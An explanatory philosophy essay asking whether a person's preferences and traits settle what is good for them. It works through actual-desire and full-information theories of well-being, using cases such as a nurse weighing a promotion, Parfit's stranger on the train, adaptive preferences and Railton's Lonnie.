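# Whether preferences and traits can settle what is good for a person

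## What is being asked when we ask what is good for someone?

In philosophy, well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Many economists and some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends only on what that person wants, or would want with better information. Others hold that it also depends on temperament, values, personal history or human nature, so even a long list of someone's wants and character traits would leave something out.

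The want-based view is prominent today in large part because of welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies how well off people are under different policies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, pleasure and pain were hard to measure and especially hard to compare between people. So economists came to see well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices.

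### Good for a person, and good in other ways

Whether something is good for a person is a different question from whether it is beautiful or morally good. One encyclopedia entry gives an example of each difference. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it is still an open question whether giving it was good for the donor.

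What is good for someone differs from what philosophers call good simpliciter, the kind of goodness a thing has when the world is better for its existing or happening. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, points out that people easily confuse the two, because the clearest example of the world getting better is somebody's life getting better. But if a torturer enjoys a long and comfortable retirement, that is good for the torturer, and many people would say it makes the world worse. Heathwood also sets aside questions about causes. Winning the lottery may improve a life, but only through its effects, such as being able to pay for college, and the philosophical question is which things are good for a person in themselves.

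Some philosophers doubt that "good for" means anything distinct from "good". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that people who call pleasure their own good can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that their having it is good, so the words "for me" add nothing. Thomas Hurka revived the argument in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. Someone who thinks a torturer's pleasure is wholly bad can still see that the torturer's life is going well for the torturer, and neither of Moore's two readings can express that judgement.

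In 1998, T. M. Scanlon questioned how useful the concept of well-being is. He argued that people can explain why they listen to a singer by saying they enjoy it, without adding that enjoyment contributes to their well-being. He also did not expect any theory to show how the ingredients of a good life compare, because so much depends on context. He may be right about the singer, but someone offered a highly paid job far from friends and family has to weigh one kind of good against another, and would naturally ask which life would be better for them.

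### Two senses of "intrinsic value"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) uses money to introduce intrinsic value in its weaker sense, which is value that a thing has not merely as a means. Money is good because of what it buys. Some of what it buys is good only for what it leads to, and so on, until we reach something good for its own sake. Enjoying a friend's company is a plausible example.

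In the stronger sense, a thing has intrinsic value only if it has that value whatever anyone's attitudes are. A rain forest would qualify if it would still be valuable had nobody ever cared about it. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) complains that writers on the environment confuse the two senses, and uses the example of an emotivist to show why they shouldn't. An emotivist thinks that calling a thing good expresses approval and states no fact. She can still approve of rain forests continuing to exist after humans have died out. She credits them with intrinsic value in the weaker sense because she values them for their own sake, but not in the stronger sense, because she thinks all value comes from attitudes like hers. O'Neill argues that people who find this contradictory have confused the source of value, which the emotivist takes to be human attitudes, with its object,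 which can be anything.

(O'Neill lists a further sense, from Moore, on which a thing's value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's non-relational properties. A species valued for its rarity wouldn't have it. The dispute about well-being doesn't turn on that sense.)

Talk of well-being has the same ambiguity. Someone who thinks that wants settle what is good for a person can say that friendship is intrinsically good for a sociable person in the weaker sense, and deny that it would benefit a contented hermit who has no wish for it. To insist that the hermit is missing out is to claim that friendship has value for people whatever their attitudes. The claim that nothing has intrinsic value is also ambiguous. In the weaker sense, it means that every good is only a means to some other good. In the stronger sense, it allows that people have ends, and denies only that those ends have any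 worth apart from somebody's attitudes.

### Preferences, utility functions and traits

To desire something is to want it. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. For example, someone who wants both tea and coffee may prefer tea, which means they want it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, "subjective" because it always belongs to some agent.

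Observers learn what a person prefers mainly from what the person reports, in conversation or on a questionnaire (a stated preference), or by inference from the person's choices (a revealed preference). The simplest rule for inferring preferences is that if a person picks one option when both are available, the person considers it at least as good as the other. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone that far, partly because people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a raffle.

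A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Suppose Ana ranks a week by the sea above a week in the mountains, and the mountains above staying at home. Here are two utility functions for her.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 3 | 100 |
| Mountains | 2 | 2 |
| Home | 1 | 1 |

Both are correct. The only thing they have to get right is the order, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. It would be a mistake to read the second column as showing that Ana is wild about the sea. (Her ranking does have to be complete, so that she can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if she ranks the sea at least as high as the mountains and the mountains at least as high as home, she ranks the sea at least as high as home. Otherwise no such numbers exist.)

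Measuring the strength of a preference takes more evidence. The usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to ask about gambles. Suppose Ana can choose either the mountains for certain or a coin toss between the sea and home. If she is indifferent, the number for the mountains should equal the average of the other two. The first function meets this condition, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. The second gives the coin toss a value of 50.5 and the mountains only 2, so it wrongly implies that Ana would prefer the gamble. Even with this method, only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, so 30, 20 and 10 would work just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

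Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, so the modern term is easy to misread. Utility numbers now come from a person's preference ranking. If Ana prefers a miserable week at her sick aunt's bedside to all three holidays, that week gets the highest number, however little she enjoys it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also the best week *for her*.

A trait is a lasting feature of a person that, unlike a preference, can be described without saying what the person wants. The best-known scheme is the Big Five, which scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, usually by questionnaire. An introvert is someone who scores low on extraversion. The score describes how the person tends to feel and behave across many situations, but not what they want in any one of them.

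### Making something good, and finding out that it is

Asking whether preferences and traits settle what is good for someone can mean asking either of two questions. The constitutive question is whether they make things good for that person, as votes make someone mayor. The informational question is whether they are enough for us to work out what is good for that person, as a reliable exit poll is enough to work out who will be mayor.

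The answers can differ. Suppose that only pleasure is good for people, and that Tom always prefers the more pleasant of any two evenings. Anyone who knew Tom's full ranking could tell which evening would be best for him, so the answer to the informational question is yes, but the answer to the constitutive question is no because the pleasure is what makes the evening good. If a head injury changed Tom's ranking but not how pleasant he would find each evening, the same evening would still be best for him.

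Suppose that getting what you want makes your life go well, and that Tom wants above all for his brother to forgive him but has told nobody. Tom's wanting it makes the forgiveness good for him, but a record of every preference he has stated would not show this.

Economists and philosophers of economics disagree in just this way. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the constitutive claim for preferences that rest on accurate information and careful judgement. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects it even for preferences that are informed and rational. Someone who rejects the claim can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) do in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They consider this evidence good so long as people are trying to benefit themselves and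 are good judges of how to do so. But people often choose for the sake of others, and often have their facts wrong. Sarch (2015) replies that nobody has yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough to serve as evidence. It seems fair to ask for this, because if preferences are only evidence, somebody has to check how good the evidence is.

Some theories look constitutive but are informational, meaning that they treat a preference or trait as evidence of what is good for someone rather than as what makes it good. Suppose a woman has no wish to learn the cello but would want to if she knew what playing it was like. Cello lessons would satisfy none of her current desires. A theorist who says they would still benefit her may be using the imagined desire only as a clue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such a view as an "objective list theory with a desire-based epistemology"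 (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). Traits raise the same issue. Quiet might be good for an introvert because it suits her nature, or her introversion might merely be a sign that she will enjoy it.

### The nurse's file

A nurse says she wants promotion to a management post. She scores as highly introverted on a personality questionnaire. Most of her satisfaction comes from her patients. An adviser has to say whether the promotion would be good for her, but has only her stated preferences and trait scores.

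The adviser would not know that she gets satisfaction from her patients, since this is neither a trait nor something she has said she wants. Nor would the adviser know why she wants the post. She might want it for the salary, to stop working nights, to sort out a badly run ward, or because everyone she trained with has already moved up. She may have no clear idea of what managers do all day. Her introversion score averages over situations, so although it seems to count against a job full of meetings, it does not show how she would find meetings in particular. A person can be at ease at a bedside and still be worn out by a committee.

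In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, the psychologist Dan McAdams argues that no description of a person is adequate without traits, but that traits alone yield little beyond a "psychology of the stranger". He places strivings, life tasks, skills and values at another level, as things tied to a particular time, place or role. A later paper, *Traits and Stories*, describes a further level, the life story through which people make sense of who they are. The nurse's wish for promotion is a striving, and her file contains none of the life story that would explain it.

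How serious this is depends on the question. If the adviser only needs to find out what would be good for her, it might be enough to ask her about the patients, find out what the post involves, and add the answers to the file. But some philosophers think that caring for the sick enriches a life whether or not the carer wants to do it. On their view, the file could record every wish she has and still leave out what makes her life go well.

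### The main positions, and the line between them

Hedonists hold that a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Actual-desire theorists hold that people benefit from getting what they in fact want. Full-information theorists hold that what benefits a person is what a fully informed version of them would want, either for themselves or for their actual self. Fumagalli requires less, only that preferences be reasonably well informed. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and perfectionists add that these things are good because they perfect human nature. On hybrid theories, a thing benefits a person only if it is worth having and the person also wants or enjoys it. One can accept any of these theories and also hold that nothing has intrinsic value in the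 stronger sense.

Philosophers often sort theories of well-being into subjective and objective, but they disagree about how to do it. One natural test, which Heathwood traces to a question Socrates might have asked, is whether things are good for people because people favour them, where favouring includes wanting, liking and caring about. This test correctly classifies desire theories as subjective, but it misclassifies the theory that well-being consists in being happy about things in one's life. A woman might be happy about her job and her children and never think about her own happiness. On the happiness theory, her happiness is good for her even though she has no attitude towards it, so the test classifies the theory as objective. This is odd, because being happy about something is a way of favouring it. To make the happiness theory count as subjective, Heathwood widens the test. A theory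 is now subjective if everything that is good for a person in itself is either something the person favours or something that involves the person's favouring.

Heathwood puts knowledge among the objective goods because a person can have a great deal of it without caring about it. Yet knowledge is at least partly a state of mind, so the line between subjective and objective goods can't be drawn between what is in the mind and what is outside it.

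Whether a theory is classified as objective or subjective matters because some arguments depend on the classification. A standard complaint about objective goods is that they can leave a person unmoved, but happiness about one's job can't. If the happiness theory counts as objective, then the complaint doesn't apply to at least one objective theory. Classifying the theory as subjective removes that exception.

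Philosophers have disagreed for some time about how to distinguish subjective from objective theories of well-being. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, disputed L. W. Sumner's way of drawing the distinction. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* objects that the usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists conflates objectivity with pluralism, the idea that there are several distinct goods. The most recent proposal, in Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), classifies a theory as subjective by the role it gives "warrantless" attitudes in making things good for a person. These are roughly attitudes that nothing about their object calls for, such as a taste for one flavour of ice cream over another. But some goods may not fit neatly into either category. In *Hybrid Goods* (2025), Wall and Sobel argue that a single good,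 such as friendship, can owe part of its value to a person's warrantless liking and part to objective features of the thing liked.

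## Can what a person actually wants settle what is good for them?

According to the actual-desire theory, people benefit from getting whatever they actually want. Most philosophers who tie well-being to desire now count only the desires a person would have with better information. Murphy (1999) argued in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that they had no good reason to abandon the simpler view, and Heathwood (2005) stated a version of it precisely enough to test in *The Problem of Defective Desires*.

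### How the theory adds up a life

Heathwood takes the object of a desire to be a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that one's sister gets well. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false, whether or not anyone feels anything. Only desires for things for their own sake count toward what is good for you. If you want to turn on the CD player only because you want to hear a band, hearing the band is good for you, but turning on the player adds nothing.

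The theory then has three parts. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad in itself. How good or bad it is depends on how strong the desire is. And the value of a life, or of any stretch of it, is the sum of these goods and bads. ("Good in itself" here means intrinsic value in the weaker sense.)

Suppose the nurse who is considering a management post wants three things for their own sake, and that managers on her ward go home at five and rarely see a patient.

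| What she wants | Strength | If she takes the post | If she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spend her days with patients | 8 | −8 | +8 |
| To see the ward well run | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| To be at home in the evenings | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Total | | +3 | −3 |

The post is better for her. The table omits her wish for the post because she wants the post only for what it would bring. If her wish to be with patients had a strength of 12, the totals would be −1 and +1, and she would do better to stay.

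These numbers have to carry more information than a utility function does. Adding ten to each of the numbers for Ana's holidays would change nothing, but adding ten to each strength in the 12, 6, 5 version would put the post ahead again. So zero has to mean not caring at all. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, reports that economists tend to derive the strengths from preferences among gambles, while philosophers more often treat them as basic facts of psychology.

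One could ask which whole life a person most wants to lead, instead of summing their satisfied desires. The answers can differ because someone may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it. The restriction to desires for ends is also open to question. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes a father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card. Seeing them seems good for him, yet he may want them only for what they lead to.

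### Why anyone would believe it

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi named the theory's central idea the principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", though Harsanyi himself went on to correct those preferences for mistakes. The principle reflects a widely shared thought that you can't benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

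The theory also explains why different things are good for different people. A week of silence is good for one person and bad for another because one wants it and the other doesn't. Friendship seems good for everyone because nearly everyone wants friends. Heathwood thinks that if someone truly had no interest in friends, it would be at least as plausible that friends would do that person no good as that they would.

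The actual-desire theory protects against paternalism, but less than it seems to. If a list of goods settles what benefits people, someone who knows the list can tell a contented hermit that he is wasting his life. The actual-desire theory does not support that claim. But Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, points out that on most desire theories people do not get to decide what makes their lives go well. He describes a poor and miserable artist who judges that it is still better for him to paint than to become an accountant. If accountancy would satisfy his desires more in total, the summing version of the theory implies that he is wrong. His own judgment settles the matter only on the version based on desires about his life as a whole.

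### Petrol and polluted water

Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin, so he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams was asking what the man has reason to do, but the example also seems to be a problem for the actual-desire theory, because drinking petrol would be bad for him.

A man who wants to drink a liquid only because he mistakes it for gin poses little problem for the view that what a person actually wants settles what is good for them. He wants, for its own sake, to drink gin or to enjoy it, so drinking the liquid satisfies no desire that counts.

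Heathwood considers a harder case, in which a thirsty man wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. The water will quench his thirst, which he wants for its own sake. Heathwood answers that the drink is good in itself but bad all things considered. If the man's life ended a few minutes after the choice, before any illness began, it would be better for him to have had the drink than to have been left with a parched throat. If his life continues, the illness frustrates so many of his desires that drinking is worse for him overall, as the theory implies when all those desires are counted. Many philosophers respond to such cases by counting only informed desires, but the cases do not require this. Murphy likewise sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it.

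Some cases of false belief even support the actual-desire theory. A man who wrongly believes that his wife loves him may feel as content as if she did. But he wants her love, not the belief that he has it, so the theory implies that he is worse off than he thinks.

### The stranger on the train

Derek Parfit raised a more damaging case in 1984. You meet a stranger who has a disease thought to be fatal, and you come to want very much for the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger gets well without your knowing. The actual-desire theory seems to imply that your life improves when the stranger recovers, and hardly anyone believes that. In 2005 Heathwood thought the theory was probably false because of cases like this, not because of the polluted river case.

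Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen at a given time unless you existed then. This excludes the desire about the stranger, but it also excludes a football supporter's strongest desire, which is for the team to win, and surely a win is good for the supporter.

Another repair is to require awareness. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) argues that people benefit only while they want a thing, have it and are aware of having it. On this view, you gain nothing from the stranger's recovery because you never hear of it, but the supporter who watches the match benefits. The view also implies that a secret affair does no harm to a spouse who never finds out, so the theory loses the advantage it had in the case of the deceived husband.

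Barrett doubts that awareness is the issue. Even if you hear that the stranger has recovered, and you never stopped wanting it, you don't seem to be better off. Barrett thinks this is because you wanted the recovery for the stranger's sake, and only what you want for your own sake is good for you. A desire has a person who wants, a thing wanted and a strength, and Barrett adds a target, the one for whose sake the person wants it. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and he can want it equally strongly either way.

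The obvious objection is that this is circular, because wanting something for someone's sake sounds like wanting it because it is good for them. Barrett has a good answer, which is that a parent can coherently tell a grown child, "You are doing very well, but you're a scoundrel, and for your sake I want you to be a better person even if it makes you worse off." So wanting something for someone's sake can't just be wanting it as a benefit to them. His amendment seems the best available, though we have to accept "for the sake of" as a basic fact of psychology with no further explanation.

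### Wanting to be badly off

The theory that people are well off when they get what they want faces the paradox of desire. Suppose a woman who loathes herself wants only to be badly off. If she is badly off, her one desire is satisfied, so on this theory she is not badly off. If she is not badly off, her one desire is frustrated, so she is badly off.

Real people want more than one thing, and this removes the paradox in most cases. Suppose that being badly off means having a total below zero, and that the woman's desire to be badly off has a strength of 4. If her other desires come to −10, satisfying this one brings her total to −6, so she is badly off, as she wanted. If they come to +10, frustrating it brings her total to +6, so she is doing well. The contradiction appears only if her other desires come to between −4 and 4. So there is no paradox in a man taking a dreary job to punish himself.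 He gets the job he wanted, but it frustrates so many of his other desires that his total may well be negative.

The theory still gives no answer for cases inside that narrow band. These cases resemble an old puzzle about truth. If someone's only belief is that all her beliefs are false, that belief is true if it is false, yet people do not conclude that beliefs are never true or false. Switching to a similar theory would not help much, because many theories that base well-being on a person's attitudes face versions of the same paradox, as Davies (2023) notes in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*.

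### Wants that shrink to fit

People who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Jon Elster named this after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if those wants have already adjusted to what people can get. Amartya Sen wrote about people in lasting poverty, such as landless labourers and subdued housewives, who learn to want little because that makes their lives bearable. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village with no reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme reached them. The actual-desire theory seems to imply that nothing was wrong if the women had what they wanted.

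Part of the reply is that they probably did not have what they wanted. People who are not angry about dirty water can still want to avoid illness and want their children to live. Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that in many supposed cases of adaptation, people settle for the best option they have while still preferring a better one. A desire theorist can say that their lives go badly because that preference is frustrated.

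Heathwood adds that satisfying a desire can benefit a person even if the desire has a bad origin. If late-night advertising makes someone want a silly gadget, and they get it and it keeps pleasing them, he thinks they are better off. He also allows that a person's set of desires can be poor if another set within reach would bring more satisfaction. For example, a girl who did not go to school has missed out on greater total satisfaction if she could have gone and would have come to want learning intensely and got it.

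In a case without those features, a woman's wants have shrunk completely, she strongly wants the few things she has, and she could never have had anything more. The actual-desire theory implies that her life is going well for her. A defender can still call her situation unjust, because a theory of well-being is not a theory of justice. But part of what seems unjust is that somebody has made *her* life worse, and the defender can't say that. This seems the hardest objection to answer without changing the theory.

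### When the desire and its object miss each other

In most of the examples so far, people want a thing while they have it. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) considers people who want a thing at one time and get it at another. Helen sang karaoke at university and didn't care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants it to be true that she sang well back then, which she did. Gary, at twenty-one, longs to live in Japan. By thirty he has lost all interest, but his company posts him there. The question is when, if ever, each of them benefits.

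| When a person benefits | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When they have the desire | At fifty | At twenty-one |
| When the wanted thing happens | At university | At thirty |
| At whichever of these comes later | At fifty | At thirty |
| At the two times taken together as one broken period | University and fifty together | Twenty-one and thirty together |
| Only if the two times coincide | Never | Never |
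| Choo's proposal | At fifty | Never |

Choo proposes that past events can benefit you once you want them to have happened, but that a future event can't benefit you if you no longer want it when it comes. The proposal rests partly on intuition. It seems good for Helen that she sang well, and Japan does not seem to benefit Gary.

The rest follows from two principles. Dale Dorsey's is that you can't benefit from something at a time when you don't desire it, because you would be indifferent to it then. That rules out a benefit to Gary at thirty. Eden Lin's is that you can't benefit until everything needed for the benefit is in place. That rules out a benefit to Gary at twenty-one, when his time in Japan was still years away. Helen at fifty meets both conditions, because she has the desire and the singing has already happened.

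(Someone might say that Gary only ever wanted to live in Japan on condition that he would still want to. Then the desire is never satisfied, and Choo gets the same verdict by another route.)

The main rival view is that desire and object must coincide in time, as in Heathwood's 2005 statement of the theory. This view also passes both tests. Choo objects that a man in Singapore is worse off if his wife, an astronaut, is unfaithful to him on the moon, and that if distance in space makes no difference, distance in time shouldn't either. The comparison is suggestive, but much still depends on whether Helen really gains anything, and Choo reports that not everyone shares his intuitions about the two cases. Anyone who accepts his view must also accept that people don't benefit from having their wishes carried out after they die, since by then they no longer want anything.

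### Choosing a thing and being drawn to it

Overvold thought that desire theories made self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice yourself, you have to act voluntarily, knowing the facts, and against your own interest. But if you act voluntarily, you do what you most want, and on a desire theory getting what you most want is best for you, so you have acted in your own interest.

The summing version of the theory can account for the simplest cases of self-sacrifice. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five others does what she most wants, but loses decades of satisfied desires. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) offers a case where this explanation fails. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had chosen differently.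 You gave something up, even though you lost no years of life, got what you most wanted and kept wanting it.

His solution is to separate two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so the option you would choose is by definition the one you want most. In the other sense, you want what genuinely attracts you and what you look forward to with some enthusiasm. You chose to let your friend have the slice, but you were attracted to eating it yourself. If only genuine attraction counts towards what is good for you, you made a small sacrifice.

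The same distinction also handles some unusual cases. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio that he sees is off, though he doesn't care about hearing anything. Turning on radios does him no good, because nothing about it attracts him. A smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes gets what he would choose at each moment, but the month is miserable. It also counts as miserable on Heathwood's account, because he is attracted to cigarettes throughout. A woman in a museum overhears someone say how awful it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she agrees. She would give up a great deal to avoid being eaten, but remaining uneaten is not a large benefit to her, because the possibility is too remote to stir her.

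Barrett's amendment also explains the pizza case, since you wanted your friend to have the slice for your friend's sake. Suppose someone is thrilled, purely for a friend's sake, that the friend has won a prize. Heathwood would count the win as good for both of them, and Barrett would count it as good only for the friend. Heathwood seems closer to the truth here, but he then needs another way to handle the case of the stranger on the train, whose recovery may attract you very much. He relies on the awareness requirement, which has the drawback already mentioned.

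### Is it the feeling that counts?

Genuine attraction involves feeling, so the feeling itself may be what benefits people. Fanciullo (2025) argues for something close to this in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*. He criticizes a recent form of the theory that getting what you positively want is the only basic good and getting what you are averse to is the only basic bad.

Fanciullo begins with how the two attitudes feel. If you want a pizza, you feel delight when it seems to be coming and disappointment when it seems not to be. If you are averse to missing a flight, you feel dread when it seems you will miss it and relief when it seems you won't. The feeling depends on how things seem, so you can feel relief in the departure hall without knowing that the plane has already left. He then asks us to compare a day spent staring at a wall and feeling nothing with four other days, each filled entirely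 with one of these feelings. The days of delight and relief seem better than the blank day, and the days of dread and disappointment seem worse.

The theory can explain why the day of disappointment is bad only by supposing that you are averse to the disappointment and are getting it. But you can hardly fail to notice that you are disappointed, so it will also seem to you that you are getting what you are averse to, and that produces dread. The theory therefore implies that disappointment is bad for you only if dread comes with it, and ordinarily it doesn't. The dread would also be bad, so you would have to be averse to it too, and that aversion would produce more dread, and so on without end. Fanciullo concludes that the feelings matter in a way this theory can't explain.

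A desire theorist can resist the step from aversion to dread. A person may dread missing a flight, which is an event in the world, but it is less clear that disliking a feeling they already have must produce a second feeling. Some desire theorists hold that an experience is pleasant just because the person having it wants to be having it. On a matching account of unpleasantness, the aversion itself makes the disappointment unpleasant, so the regress never starts. Fanciullo himself leaves open a version on which feeling relief just *is* seeing an aversion as frustrated.

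He acknowledges that his argument also doesn't establish hedonism. If it works, feelings are good or bad for people independently of any further desires. But satisfying a desire might also count for something when nobody feels the satisfaction, as when someone wants their wife to be faithful and she is.

### What a stated preference is worth

If the actual-desire theory is true, things are good for people because they want them, and what people say is only evidence of what they want. Suppose someone wants a slice but lies, "I couldn't eat another thing," and lets a friend take it. Both the stated preference (what the person says) and the revealed preference (what the person chooses) are misleading evidence of what the person wants. Heathwood accepts that desires in his sense are harder to measure than choices, but replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of well-being true.

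Honest people misreport what they want too. They report means as if they were ends, as the nurse does when she says she wants the post. They report what they approve of wanting, like the smoker who says he wants not to smoke. They may also report a desire that won't last, like Gary at twenty-one, or give a different answer when the wording of the question changes.

Even an accurate ranking of a person's desires would not show how strong each one is. Surveys often ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, which Plant notes takes half a minute or less. The answer may be useful evidence on almost any theory of well-being, but it records a judgement about a life, and people can judge that their lives are going well while many of their particular desires go unmet.

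So the nurse's adviser should ask why she wants the promotion and whether she looks forward to any of the work, rather than just whether she wants it. She could answer truthfully and still not know how badly she will miss her patients.

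## Would the wants of a fully informed version of the person settle it?

If the nurse could spend a year as a manager before deciding, she would find out how much she misses her patients. Full-information theorists hold that what is good for her is what she would want if she knew everything of that kind. On this view, her good still depends on her own attitudes, but on the ones she would have if she knew more. The theory can therefore explain how people get exactly what they wanted and end up no better off.

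### From Mill to Brandt

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On the test Mill inspired, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that one does more for the person's well-being, whatever else is true of the two. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the results of every course open to him. In 1971, John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives, taking a person's good to be, roughly, the plan of life she would choose after careful thought and with full knowledge of the relevant facts.

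Richard Brandt turned the idea into a psychological test in 1979. The person thinks about each relevant piece of information, repeatedly and vividly, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. The information includes the science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic, but no value judgements (Velleman 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*). So a sailor's taste for tobacco could have passed the test in 1600, when no science counted against it. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb (1995) objected that this limit makes what is good for a person depend implausibly on the date.

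Peter Railton removed the limit in 1986. He also, Murphy notes, looks to second-order desires (desires about what to desire), unlike Sidgwick and Brandt.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets out a procedure with four steps.

1. Take an actual person, A, with A's wants, tastes and circumstances.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to achieve an end.
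3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, supposing he were to find himself in A's actual condition.
4. Identify the facts about A and A's circumstances that lead A+ to this answer. Railton calls them the reduction basis.

A thing is good for A if it would satisfy an interest of A's that rests on such facts.

Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves the familiar comfort of a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to act as if he did.

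Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad recovers and Lonnie stays listless. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better, and this explanation works even if Tad was only lucky. Lonnie's beliefs about his interests would not explain it, since he could be convinced that he needed milk.

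We can't settle what is good for A by asking what A+ wants for himself, though that may seem simpler. A+ presumably doesn't want any more information because he already knows everything, but this doesn't mean that learning is of no use to A. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another example. If a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems, his wish to get back to them has little bearing on what would make the uneducated labourer's life go well.

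On Railton's view, facts about A make things good for A and explain what A+ would want for A, though people often describe him as claiming that A+'s wants make those things good. He compares A+ to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and judges that a certain rate of decay has a probability of one fifth. The physical facts, not the physicist's judgement, make the probability one fifth, and they also explain the judgement. In the same way, the facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

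Railton calls the kind of goodness he is defining non-moral goodness, and notes in *Facts and Values* (1986) that people often call it intrinsic value. It is intrinsic only in the weaker sense, because on his account some things are good for Lonnie as ends but would not be if Lonnie were made differently.

Traits affect the procedure in two ways. Lonnie's tastes, and his ability to acquire new ones, are among the facts that Lonnie-Plus takes into account. Lonnie-Plus is also a version of Lonnie, so he has his own temperament, which affects how he reacts to what he knows. Most of the problems with the procedure come from Lonnie-Plus's own traits.

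### Which traits does the adviser keep?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that how a fully informed version of a person responds to information depends on that version's traits. The same complete and vivid account of a week of committee meetings will put one person off and attract another. So before anyone can say what the fully informed version would want, someone has to choose which of the person's traits it keeps.

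Some facts are hard to take in fully without the right emotional capacities, so a fully informed adviser may not be able to keep all of the person's traits. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, gives the example of a man who freely points out his friends' faults. To know fully what this is like for his friends, the adviser has to be able to feel with them, and the blunt man may not be able to. If we give the adviser empathy, she will understand, but she will also care about things he doesn't, and he may ask why her wishes should matter to him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order the chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. According to Shemmer, Rosati also thinks that so much new information might give the adviser traits that the person would have good reason to find repugnant.

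Learning all the facts can change a person's traits, and a list of her current preferences and traits doesn't show which changes would make her fully informed self a better judge of what is good for her and which would make that self somebody else. This is a problem for a full-information theorist who hopes to work out what is good for her by adding all the facts to such a list.

There are two good replies. Norlin suggests requiring only that the adviser have all the information the person can take in, so that the adviser needs no new emotional capacities. This keeps the adviser recognizable, though the blunt man's adviser will then be nearly as obtuse about his friends as he is. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If the blunt man would like to be kinder, then an adviser with more empathy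 reflects a motive he already has. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the procedure then requires knowing what kind of person he hopes to be, which neither a trait score nor a list of things he wants to have would show.

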